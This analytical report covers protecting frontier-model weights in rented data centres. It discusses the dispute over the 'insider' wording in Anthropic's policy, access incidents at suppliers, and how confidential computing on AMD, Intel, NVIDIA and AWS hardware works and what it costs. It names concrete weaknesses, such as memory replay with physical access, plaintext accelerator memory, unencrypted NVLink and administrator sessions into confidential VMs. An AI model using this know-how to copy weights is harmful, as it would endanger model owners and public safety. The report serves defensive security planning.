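Habryka concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy, although he did not consider its choice of hosts especially reckless. The second step is a reasonable inference from where the service was on sale. The fourth is less certain, because he relied partly on the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. It recommends protections that he believed most data centres lacked, but readers cannot tell from the recommendations which ones Anthropic's hosts had already adopted.

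Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka asked whether this meant a provider could not extract the weights even with an executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered that the May change on insiders addressed the concern.

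Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said more explicitly that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was anywhere near its current capabilities. At that level of capability, he was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups.

The disagreement then shifted to the meaning of "insider". The policy defined a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought that most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if it also applied to cloud companies, whereas the people he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to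 the weights, and that he doubted there were thousands of them at Anthropic's partners. He said he did not know why the policy used the broader wording.

A data-centre manager can usually reach the machines but has no permission to use the weights. Under the broad definition, that manager is a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic has not promised to protect the weights from them. Under Karnofsky's narrower definition, the manager is not an excluded insider, so Anthropic's defences would have to stop a corporate espionage team that relied on the manager. Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite difficult to copy the weights, but said he was not confident. Habryka thought they probably could, but was not certain either.

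The change log supports Habryka's reading of the wording, since its reason for excluding insiders refers to a small number of employees, which is hard to apply to the staff of three cloud companies. The two disagreed less about the likelihood of the theft than their argument suggests. Habryka put the chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft had a team capable of it at about 50 percent, but the chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year at only about 6 percent. A successful theft would be less likely still. A cloud company caught stealing from a customer would face prosecution and could lose the trust its hosting business depends on.

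The low figure applies only to theft that a provider's management orders. A bribed technician, or someone who has hacked an administrator's account, could use some of the same access without management's approval. It is therefore more useful for an owner to map what people can physically and technically do than whether they count as insiders.

Habryka suggested fixing the policy by adding an explicit exception for major computing providers, using a different word for the excluded group, or at least defining "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for clarification in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, in place by July, does not mention the staff of cloud providers. It refers to employees, contractors and "other insiders", and it discusses insiders with the highest levels of access only in connection with AI that can automate research. That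 discussion is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

Under Version 3.4, companies in a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft might fall under such a regime because they develop frontier models as well as hosting Claude, so Anthropic could stop treating them as threats. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises it, still counts corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and still excludes sophisticated insiders. It remains unclear which of these two groups a provider's staff belong to.

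### Incidents at hosts and suppliers

The best-documented access incident of 2026 took place at suppliers that did not host the model, so a map limited to data centres would have left them out. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key let them send prompts to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. It did not let them copy the model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed weights or customer data.

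In March 2025, a hacker offered to sell login records supposedly taken from the cloud of Oracle, one of the hosts. Oracle told customers in April that the hacker had published usernames from two obsolete servers. It said that these servers had never been part of its main cloud service and that no customer's environment there had been penetrated. Oracle did not mention model weights.

No hosting company or model owner appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights from a rented data centre. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place, a thief has good reason to keep quiet, and the logs that would reveal the copying may belong to the provider.

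## How confidential computing protects weights while a model runs

Confidential computing is meant to hide the weights in memory from the cloud provider's hypervisor while the provider still starts, powers and repairs the machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who already controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

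The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose definition Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims to make attacks by whoever runs the platform no longer "economically or logically viable", not to make theft impossible. Even this standard is hard to meet for a frontier model, because a thief could justify spending a great deal on the attack.

### The route through one serving machine

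For example, a cloud provider might start a confidential virtual machine on a server with AMD or Intel processors and eight NVIDIA accelerators. The model owner's serving program runs inside that virtual machine.

| Where the weights are | Who could read them without the protection | Who still can with it |
|---|---|---|
| File in the provider's storage | Storage administrators, or anyone who copies the disk | Anyone who can obtain the decryption key |
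| Memory of the virtual machine | Anyone who controls the hypervisor | Anyone who can run code inside the virtual machine, or who defeats the processor's protection |
| Link to the accelerator | Host software, or someone with a device that records the link's traffic | Anyone with the link's keys; the host still sees the size and timing of transfers |
| Accelerator memory | Host administrators and users of debugging tools | Anyone who can run code inside the virtual machine, subvert NVIDIA's firmware or probe inside the chip package |
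| Outgoing answers | Anyone who can make any program on the machine send the weights out | Anyone who can make the approved program do so |

Programs on the host fetch the encrypted weights and pass them into the virtual machine through a narrow channel. After a successful attestation check, the virtual machine receives the key and decrypts the weights. It can decrypt them in pieces, sending each piece to an accelerator and then erasing its own copy. If the serving software keeps a copy in the processor's memory to speed up restarts, both that memory and the accelerator hold the weights and need protection.

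### How AMD and Intel isolate a virtual machine

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's technology, in which a small separate processor on the chip creates a new encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that handles all traffic between the processor and main memory. The controller encrypts data going to memory and decrypts it coming back, so data is readable in the processor's caches but not in the memory modules. The hypervisor never has the key. When the hypervisor takes control from the virtual machine, the hardware also encrypts the contents of the processor's registers, which AMD's first version left readable.

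With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with memory. It maps each address the virtual machine uses to a physical page, a 4-kilobyte block of memory. It could restore a page's old contents or substitute another page without being able to read either.

SEV-SNP prevents this with the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every page and takes up about 8 gigabytes on a server with 2 terabytes of main memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where it belongs and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write there. If the hypervisor substitutes a page, the virtual machine has not accepted the new one, so its next access to that page causes an exception. The operating system inside the virtual machine should then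 shut down. If it accepted the new page instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages unnoticed, so the protection depends partly on the owner's software.

Intel's TDX has the same purpose. It also gives each virtual machine its own temporary key and encrypts data in the memory controller, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing by IBM and Ohio State University. It differs mainly in how it controls the mapping of addresses to memory. The TDX module, which is software signed by Intel, manages the mapping for private memory, and the hypervisor has to request changes from it.

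Disks and network cards normally cannot read this private memory. To exchange data with them, the virtual machine marks some pages as shared, which the hypervisor can also read. The serving program therefore has to encrypt secrets before writing them there.

### Why the memory encryption is deterministic

SEV-SNP and TDX both make the ciphertext depend on the physical address. Leaving out some details of the standard, the calculation for one 16-byte block is

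C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T.

P is the content, C is the ciphertext, E is encryption with the virtual machine's key, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and T is a value calculated from the address. Identical blocks at different addresses therefore produce different ciphertexts, which stops an attacker from moving encrypted data around. But because nothing in the formula changes over time, the same content at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes.

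Adding a version number to the formula would fix this, but the processor would have to store a number for every block of memory and stop an attacker from restoring an old number along with the old data. The usual way to stop this is a tree of checksums whose top stays inside the chip. An 8-byte number for every 64 bytes would take 250 gigabytes on a server with 2 terabytes of memory, before counting the checksums, and many reads would need extra steps. Early versions of Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, used this system for a protected area of about 128 megabytes, but SEV-SNP and TDX protect whole servers and leave it out.

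Someone who can see a virtual machine's encrypted memory can tell when a block changes and when it returns to an earlier value. If a program keeps a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address, two ciphertexts alternate there, and an observer who knows the program may be able to work out which is which. AMD's current processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues note that an owner can require this feature when starting the virtual machine and confirm through attestation that it is on. The feature works inside the processor, so it doesn't hide the ciphertext from equipment attached to the wires leading to the memory modules.

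Such equipment could also record a block and put it back later. The processor would decrypt the old block normally because it does not check whether the data is the latest version. The Reverse Map Table would not reveal the change either, since the page would still have the right owner and address. AMD's promise that a virtual machine always reads what it last wrote therefore holds against a malicious hypervisor but not against someone with physical access to the memory. Researchers have built working equipment that does this, and AMD says SEV-SNP is not designed to stop such attacks.

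The weights are less exposed to this weakness than other data because they do not change while the model runs, so an attacker who watches for changes in their ciphertext learns little. Small secrets in the same memory, such as the key that decrypts the weight file, are at greater risk because calculations that use them leave a pattern in the ciphertext.

### The encrypted link to the accelerator

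An NVIDIA accelerator in confidential mode starts with secure boot, which checks NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it, then prevents changes until the next reset. The NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine then establishes a shared secret with the accelerator, and both derive their encryption keys from it. The owner should not send any weights until attestation has confirmed that the accelerator is genuine and correctly configured.

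The accelerator can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again and places them in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator collects them over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on devices, and decrypts them on arrival. A device recording PCIe traffic or a hypervisor reading the buffer gets only ciphertext.

This link has the freshness check that the processor's memory lacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that both ends keep a count of messages and use it in the encryption. As a result, the same content produces a different ciphertext each time, and an old message fails the receiver's check. Counting is easy on a link because messages arrive in order. A processor reads and writes memory in any order, so it would need a separate count for every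 block.

A newer method lets the accelerator use the virtual machine's private memory directly, with hardware encrypting the PCIe link. The processor, the accelerator and any switch between them must all support it. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver version 590 still used bounce buffers for both Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, and that initial support for the new method reached Linux only in February 2026.

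Independent checks of the link are incomplete. Gu and colleagues studied an H100, a Hopper accelerator, and identified six data paths between it and the virtual machine. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypted the contents but not the metadata, so the host could track the commands and might be able to reorder or repeat them. How long some transfers took also indicated their size. None of the findings exposed weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

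CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its accelerators, handles the transfers that carry the weights. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed source, and Gu and colleagues understood this path less well than the others they studied. They saw CUDA obtain the right encryption keys and concluded that it should encrypt the data, but they rated the path's security as unknown, so an owner mostly has to trust NVIDIA for this step.

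### Whether NVIDIA encrypts accelerator memory

Once the weights arrive, an H100 stores them in a protected region that covers most of its memory. A hardware firewall blocks the host from reading this region. The chip's compute units cannot write outside the region while they are using it, and its copy engines encrypt data before moving it to unprotected memory. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters and hardware debugging connections that could reveal what the chip is doing. The baseboard management controller can still read the chip's health but not the customer's data.

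Gu and colleagues tested another part of this firewall, the part that hides the accelerator's control registers. They read about 4.2 million locations from the host. In ordinary mode, roughly 333,000 returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, but NVIDIA has not published what most of those locations are for.

Sources conflict on whether the accelerator encrypts its own memory. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories". Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory while it works. They list 44 keys that the driver and an H100 derive from their shared secret, all of which protect communication rather than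 stored data. The list doesn't rule out memory encryption, because a chip could create a memory key without involving the driver.

The clearest evidence on which accelerators encrypt traffic to their memory comes from NVIDIA's release notes (2025). NVIDIA states there that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell accelerator with memory chips outside its package, encrypts this traffic. It makes no such statement for Hopper accelerators or the B200, the Blackwell chip for large AI servers. The H100, a Hopper accelerator, has its memory in the same package as the processor, where the wires are much harder to reach.

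| Accelerator | Protection of its memory | Link to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | Access control; the contents are plaintext | Plaintext |
| B200 (Blackwell) | Access control; NVIDIA does not mention encryption | Encrypted, with later drivers |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Access control, and encrypted traffic to external memory | One accelerator per virtual machine in August 2025 |
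| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Described as protected, without mention of encryption | Part of one protected domain |

An owner should therefore assume that the memory of an H100, H200 or B200 holds the weights in plaintext. Reading them with a probe would mean opening the package, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not intend confidential mode to stop sophisticated physical attacks of this kind. The access controls also depend on the firmware, so a serious flaw in it could expose the plaintext weights without anyone opening the package.

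### When one accelerator is not enough

The 2-terabyte example model needs at least 25 H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, so data also has to travel between accelerators. NVIDIA connects them with NVLink, which is faster than PCIe. On Hopper, encrypting this traffic would require sending it through the copy engines, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA instead offers a mode for eight accelerators that treats NVLink as trusted and sends data over it unencrypted.

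According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a physical attack could expose this traffic, but equipment for decoding NVLink may be difficult to obtain. That may deter a bribed technician, but a state could probably build the equipment or take it from a supplier. During normal operation, the traffic is mostly intermediate results, because each accelerator keeps its own share of the weights. However, the weights themselves may cross the link if the software loads them onto one accelerator and distributes them from there.

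Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink at close to full speed, but the feature took time to reach customers. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted links among up to eight Blackwell accelerators, but according to that month's release notes, each confidential virtual machine could use only one B200. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver 590.

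Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, so the example model would still need more than one server. The confidential virtual machines on those servers would have to authenticate one another and encrypt what they exchange. NVIDIA's August 2025 notes also rule out GPUDirect RDMA, which lets accelerators in different servers exchange data without going through the main processors. Every transfer between servers therefore had to pass through a virtual machine that encrypted it.

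Vera Rubin NVL72, a later NVIDIA system that fills a rack, avoids most of this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes it as a single security domain of 72 accelerators and 36 processors, including the links between them. The example model would fit easily in one rack. However, an intruder who breaks into this larger domain may reach the whole model instead of one server's share.

### Native and bridged designs

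A native design is one of two ways that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe for bringing an accelerator into a confidential system. The accelerator has its own TEE, with isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest version of this design, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. The main processor passes along ciphertext it can't read, so its software doesn't need a TEE. In the other version, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

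NVIDIA's current accelerators follow the second version, because their confidential mode works only together with a confidential virtual machine. The weights can therefore leak through the processor's TEE even when the accelerator has no flaw. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who takes over the virtual machine also defeats the accelerator's protection, because the virtual machine has full authority to configure the accelerator.

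A bridged design uses an accelerator that has no confidential mode or does not use it. The system attaches the accelerator to a TEE on the main processor and blocks all other software from reaching the accelerator. For example, the processor or hypervisor might let only certain cores communicate with it. Alternatively, the owner can treat a whole virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator inside its boundary. This is simpler, but it adds an operating system and its services to the software that an attacker could exploit.

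Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the bridged approach is not airtight, because the weights travel unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator and anyone who can tap that connection can read them. To be secure, the design also needs encrypted memory, isolation within the accelerator and a way to turn off debugging. If the hypervisor enforces the access rules, the owner has to trust the provider's software again, which confidential computing was mainly meant to avoid.

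A bridged design can still be worth using because it can protect weights from ordinary administrators and other customers, and it works with accelerators that have no TEE. But it does not suit an owner that wants protection from the provider itself or from someone with physical access.

### Why the serving program must be unable to output the weights

A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents outsiders from reading the memory of the program inside it, but it does not restrict what that program sends out. The serving program must decrypt the weights and needs an outside connection to receive prompts and return answers. If it contains a function that can write the weights to a file or a network connection, an attacker who triggers that function can steal them without breaking any encryption.

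Ordinary AI software commonly includes such functions, which developers use to save copies of models, record internal values to find errors, and write memory to disk after a crash. Encrypting answers all the way to the user makes a leak harder to notice, because the provider can measure how much data leaves the machine but cannot read it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program that loads the weights to use them only as inference requires. In their design, the program communicates only with the host, through one predefined channel. It reads both the weights and the model's architecture from the encrypted file, so the same program can serve many models and rarely needs to change. This gives reviewers time to examine it thoroughly.

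The program file is usually unencrypted, so it must not contain secrets. An owner that builds its model's layout into the program to make it run faster may reveal that layout to the provider. A general loader avoids this but may rule out some optimisations.

Even if the approved program has no obvious export functions, a flaw in the code that reads prompts or network messages could let an attacker run new code inside the TEE, with the same access to the weights as that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend leaving out unnecessary libraries, open connections and other third-party components. This is easier for a small loader than for a complete serving system, which may include Linux, Python, PyTorch and CUDA. The owner also needs a limit on outgoing data that works even if the program has flaws.

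Administrator access can also expose the weights. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) warns that a Kubernetes administrator may be able to use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. The paper's system checks the application separately, releases keys only to that application, and turns off operating system functions that copy a program's memory.

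NVIDIA's reference design also treats the infrastructure's administrators as untrusted and includes policies that limit what they can ask a virtual machine to do. Keeping administrators out therefore depends on those policies, and an owner that leaves remote login enabled can lose the protection even if all the hardware works.

### What the owner still has to trust

The trusted computing base of the example server consists of everything that could expose the weights by failing:

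- the main processor and its firmware, including AMD's separate security processor or Intel's TDX module
- the accelerators, their firmware and any unencrypted links between them
- the operating system, NVIDIA driver and CUDA software inside the virtual machine
- the serving program and all its libraries
- the services that check attestation and release the key.

With confidential computing, the owner of the weights no longer has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the storage system or other customers' programs. This matters because many people at a cloud provider can change those components. But the owner must instead place much of that trust in AMD or Intel and in NVIDIA, suppliers that many of the owner's sites share.

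Confidential computing also still requires some trust in the cloud provider. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP treats the company running the hypervisor as an attacker but trusts whoever hosts the hardware not to carry out invasive physical attacks. On a public cloud, these are usually the same company. Trusting the host in this way is reasonable if the main concern is a hacked management system or a dishonest engineer working remotely, but less so if a state can send someone into the building. This threat model also falls short of RAND's requirement that a TEE at SL4 withstand physical attacks.

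### Calculating on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would shorten this list considerably. The accelerators would compute on encrypted weights and produce encrypted answers, and the owner would keep the key on its own machines, so neither the provider nor the chip makers would ever have the plaintext.

The obstacle to running a large model under homomorphic encryption is the amount of calculation. A model that uses all of its trillion parameters for every token (a word or part of a word) needs about a trillion multiplications per token. Each operation on encrypted numbers takes far more computation than an ordinary one, and the numbers take up more memory. Each multiplication also adds a small error, called noise, which the system has to remove periodically in a slow extra step. Many other operations in the model, such as comparing numbers, are even harder to do on encrypted data.

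Language models add a further difficulty because they must produce each token before they can calculate the next. At every step, the owner would have to decrypt the result and return the chosen token, or the accelerators would have to choose it under encryption, which adds computation.

A faster homomorphic encryption scheme could overturn the negative judgement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic reached in June 2025. The system that Schambach and colleagues presented in 2026 still decrypts the model inside TEEs, so researchers were continuing to build on trusted hardware, but this is not a measure of how far homomorphic encryption has advanced.

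## Comparing the chips and clouds, and what protection costs

NVIDIA makes most of the confidential hardware described so far, but frontier companies also use or have ordered chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. When elsiejang1 surveyed the accelerators behind American frontier models in April 2026, only NVIDIA's had a TEE on the chip itself. Since then NVIDIA has extended its support to larger systems, and Google has announced a TPU for confidential inference.

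In the table, "unknown" means that neither the survey nor the vendor's announcements give a clear answer.

| Chip | Own TEE | Memory protection | Links between chips | Remote attestation | Physical attacks the vendor aims to stop | Clouds with a protected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Access control only | Unencrypted | Yes | Basic ones | Azure, Google Cloud |
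| NVIDIA Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Access control; no encryption stated | Encrypted, up to 8 chips | Yes | Basic ones | Several support NVIDIA's technology, but the exact chips are unknown |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | Yes | Encrypted traffic to memory | One chip per virtual machine in August 2025 | Yes | Basic ones | Google Cloud, in preview in June 2026 |
| NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Yes, support added in October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Google Cloud |
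| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Protected; encryption unknown | Encrypted, 72 chips | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AMD Instinct | No, but it can join the processor's TEE | Unknown | Unknown | Through the processor | Taps on the link to the processor | Unknown |
| Google TPU, up to the seventh generation | No | No encryption | Unknown | Host machine only | Unknown | None |
| Google TPU 8tx | Announced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Google Cloud, "coming soon" |
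| AWS Trainium and Inferentia | No | No encryption | Unknown | Host software, through Nitro | Unknown | None; AWS relies on Nitro |

The AMD and Amazon rows rest on the April survey, so an owner should check them with the vendors before signing a contract.

NVIDIA's promise about physical attacks is narrower than it looks because it depends partly on the processor maker. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe basic attacks as those using devices placed on PCIe or on the wires to main memory. The memory wires belong to the AMD or Intel processor, and AMD does not promise to stop replay attacks there.

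### What the clouds offer

Jiemian News (2026) reported that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026. With it, a model owner rents whole servers from a cloud, manages its own software on them, and relies on hardware isolation and attestation to keep the provider out. NVIDIA also extended confidential computing to Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack that links 72 accelerators, and to eight-chip Rubin servers. Google Cloud added support on its A4X Max machines, which use the newer GB300 version of the rack. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale also support NVIDIA's technology.

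According to NVIDIA, OpenAI was already using GB200 and GB300 racks in Google Cloud in April for large-scale inference, including for ChatGPT. NVIDIA announced confidential computing support for these racks six months later, so this service probably began without it.

A cloud can offer confidential computing hardware and still require the owner to trust the provider. Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*, tested confidential H100s on Azure and noted that they still had to trust Azure because Microsoft's virtual machine code was closed-source. A smaller question about Google Cloud is which version of AMD's processor protection it uses. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced confidential machines with the RTX PRO 6000 in every region that sells the ordinary version, and named AMD SEV as the processor's protection. NVIDIA recommends the later SEV-SNP, which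 also guards memory against tampering. "SEV" may just be shorthand for the whole family, but an owner should check which version it is renting.

Google's own chips may soon support confidential computing. A Google representative confirmed to elsiejang1 at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not support it, and said Google might add support to its roadmap if demand grew. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* now lists the TPU 8tx as coming soon, "optimized for secure and confidential inference" and aimed at governments and regulated companies. Before relying on it, an owner would need to know how the chip isolates memory, whether it encrypts its links and who signs its attestation. In customers' own data centres, Google instead offers Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, in a preview that NVIDIA announced in April.

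AMD uses SEV-TIO, an extension that lets a confidential virtual machine set up an encrypted, authenticated connection to an Instinct accelerator. This improves on a bridged design with an unencrypted link, but elsiejang1 notes that the accelerator has no secure area of its own. VentureBeat presents AMD's Helios rack as an open-standards alternative to Vera Rubin. Open standards make it easier to combine parts from different makers, but they aren't evidence that Helios protects weights as well as Vera Rubin does.

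Other serving chips add few options so far. Schambach and colleagues include Graphcore's IPU among accelerators with TEE features, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to serve frontier models on it. OpenAI's custom chip, developed with Broadcom, was due from 2026, and its protections are unknown.

### Amazon's Nitro System

Amazon's Trainium chip has no TEE, so the model owner has to rely on Amazon's attempt to remove its own staff's access to the server around the chip. The Nitro System moves storage, networking and management onto separate cards that Amazon builds, and leaves only a small hypervisor on the main processor. Amazon's engineers maintain the servers without logging in, using a limited set of commands that cannot read a customer's memory.

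NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reviewed the design for Amazon and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine these claims. The review is useful evidence about the architecture, but it can't establish that every server runs the software as described, or that later updates have kept the same properties.

AWS also offers attestation, which checks that a machine is running trusted software before it decrypts the weights. But the owner of the weights still has to trust Amazon, which runs the machines being checked. Nitro should stop a bribed engineer who has only the normal maintenance tools. It offers much less protection if Amazon's management or an intruder in the update system changes the software, or if a court orders Amazon to change it.

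Nitro may be good enough for an owner worried about individual employees of the cloud provider. If the provider itself is a possible attacker, NVIDIA's confidential mode is better because it does not rely on the provider's hypervisor. Neither meets SL4's condition on physical attacks. Anthropic uses Trainium on a large scale, so the security of much of its computing capacity depends on trusting Amazon.

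According to elsiejang1, customers who rent NVIDIA chips from AWS can use both protections together. An owner should confirm this with Amazon, because NVIDIA's mode requires a processor running TDX or SEV, and Jiemian News does not list AWS among the clouds that support it.

### What protection costs on Blackwell

Until recently, the usual objection to confidential computing was that it made models too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested this on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same disks and chips. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection works. Both work at Confidential.ai.

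Their main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters that uses about 6 billion of them for each token. With 32 simultaneous requests, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048, the eight-chip setup lost about 3 percent of its throughput. Other workloads lost far more:

| Model and chips | Workload | Tokens per second, off | Tokens per second, on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
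| Qwen3-8B, one B200 | 64 requests, standard SGLang | 11,137 | 6,805 | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, one B200 | Batch of 8, standard vLLM | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one B200 | 64 requests | 2,637 | 2,592 | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 128 requests, 2,048-token answers | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | 16 requests, 32,768-token prompts | 1,155 | 1,159 | None |

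SGLang and vLLM are widely used open-source programs for serving models. Most of the MiniMax figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points.

The slowdown was worst for Qwen3-8B, and users would notice it. The average wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds, and the time for each later token rose from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds. Nemotron's time per token rose only from 21.81 to 22.17 milliseconds.

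Much of the difference comes from how often the processor has to give the accelerator instructions. In confidential mode each instruction crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. During each step, in which the model produces one token for every request, vLLM sends about 185 of them:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

An unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay from protection made each step about 50% longer and cut throughput by a third. The serving program can avoid most of this delay by recording a series of instructions as a CUDA graph, which the processor starts with one command. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

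SGLang lost time for another reason. It normally copies the latest tokens from the accelerator while the next step runs, but confidential mode forces it to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without protection. They report a remaining loss of under 1 percent on a single chip. The loss may be larger for small models, because this figure comes from a 72-billion-parameter model, whose longer steps make fixed delays less important. Even on that model, the loss was 6.5 percent for one combination of prompt and answer length.

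Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. Protection cut NVLink's bandwidth by 11 to 18 percent in direct transfers and made short writes take about four times as long. For one common operation that combines results from all the chips, Asad and Grunseid report a 10 percent loss, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, which is 16 percent.

The chips exchange the most data while they read a prompt. A long answer spreads the resulting overhead over many tokens, so MiniMax lost 14 percent with short answers and very little with long ones. Using fewer chips also reduces the loss. Four B200s lost only 1.5 percent and still delivered 94 percent of the throughput of eight. An owner could therefore serve more users by running two copies of such a model on one server, but this would put twice as many copies of the weights in memory.

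Training slows down more under protection because the chips communicate constantly. Two models of roughly 40 billion parameters took 11 to 13 percent longer per training step on eight B200s, and a lower-precision number format raised the slowdown to 24 percent.

NVIDIA's own results are similar. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* covers a B300 server running Qwen3.5-397B with the new software fixes. For 1,024-token prompts and answers, throughput fell by 2.0 to 7.5 percent depending on the number of requests. For 8,192-token prompts, it fell by 1.0 to 3.6 percent. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached that figure, and the average loss was about 4 percent.

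### Loading, memory and larger models

Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, but a busy service does it rarely. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes per second over the encrypted link to one accelerator, compared with about 52 without encryption. If 16 B200s each load their 125-gigabyte share of the 2-terabyte example model at the same time, the transfer takes between 13 and 36 seconds instead of about 2.5. Keeping part of the model in the processor's memory and fetching it during use would be a much bigger problem, because those transfers would slow every answer.

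Confidential mode reserves 700 megabytes of memory on each B200, less than half a percent of the total. It does not raise power consumption, and in the slowest tests the chips drew less power because they were often idle.

The example model needs more than one B200 server, but none of these tests used a model that needs more than one server. Confidential mode forces traffic between servers to detour through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid expected this to make large deployments harder, but they did not measure its effect. An eight-chip B300 server has slightly over 2 terabytes of accelerator memory, so the example model would barely fit and leave little room for users' conversations. The 72-chip racks avoid the problem, but the 3 percent result from a single B200 server may not apply to them.

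### Earlier results on Hopper

Studies of Hopper GPUs show why confidential computing had a reputation for being slow, and why their figures are a poor guide now. In 2025 Biderman and colleagues measured a performance loss of 22 percent for a 3-billion-parameter model on an H100 and 0.3 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model. Schambach and colleagues later found losses of 35 to 63 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H200, and the losses were largest at small batch sizes.

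Both studies used small models, in which fixed delays take up a larger share of each step. They also used different serving software and processors, so the difference between their results is weak evidence about the chips themselves. Their attestation timings are still useful because the Blackwell tests did not include attestation. Biderman and colleagues recorded 2 to 6 seconds for each new chat, including calls to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services. Schambach and colleagues recorded 1.2 seconds, but they ran the checking service on the same machine and skipped some checks. An owner that attests a server only when it starts would hardly notice either delay.

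### Choosing where a model runs

An owner with several kinds of chip is safest running its most sensitive model only on chips with their own TEE. Suppose, with invented figures, that Trainium provides 40 percent of the owner's serving capacity, TPUs 30 percent and recent NVIDIA systems 30 percent. If the model needs 25 percent of the total, it fits on the NVIDIA systems even if running in the TEE reduces their capacity by 5 percent, and the other models can use everything else. The owner loses only about 1.3 percent of its total capacity, but it can't move the sensitive model to other chips when demand jumps.

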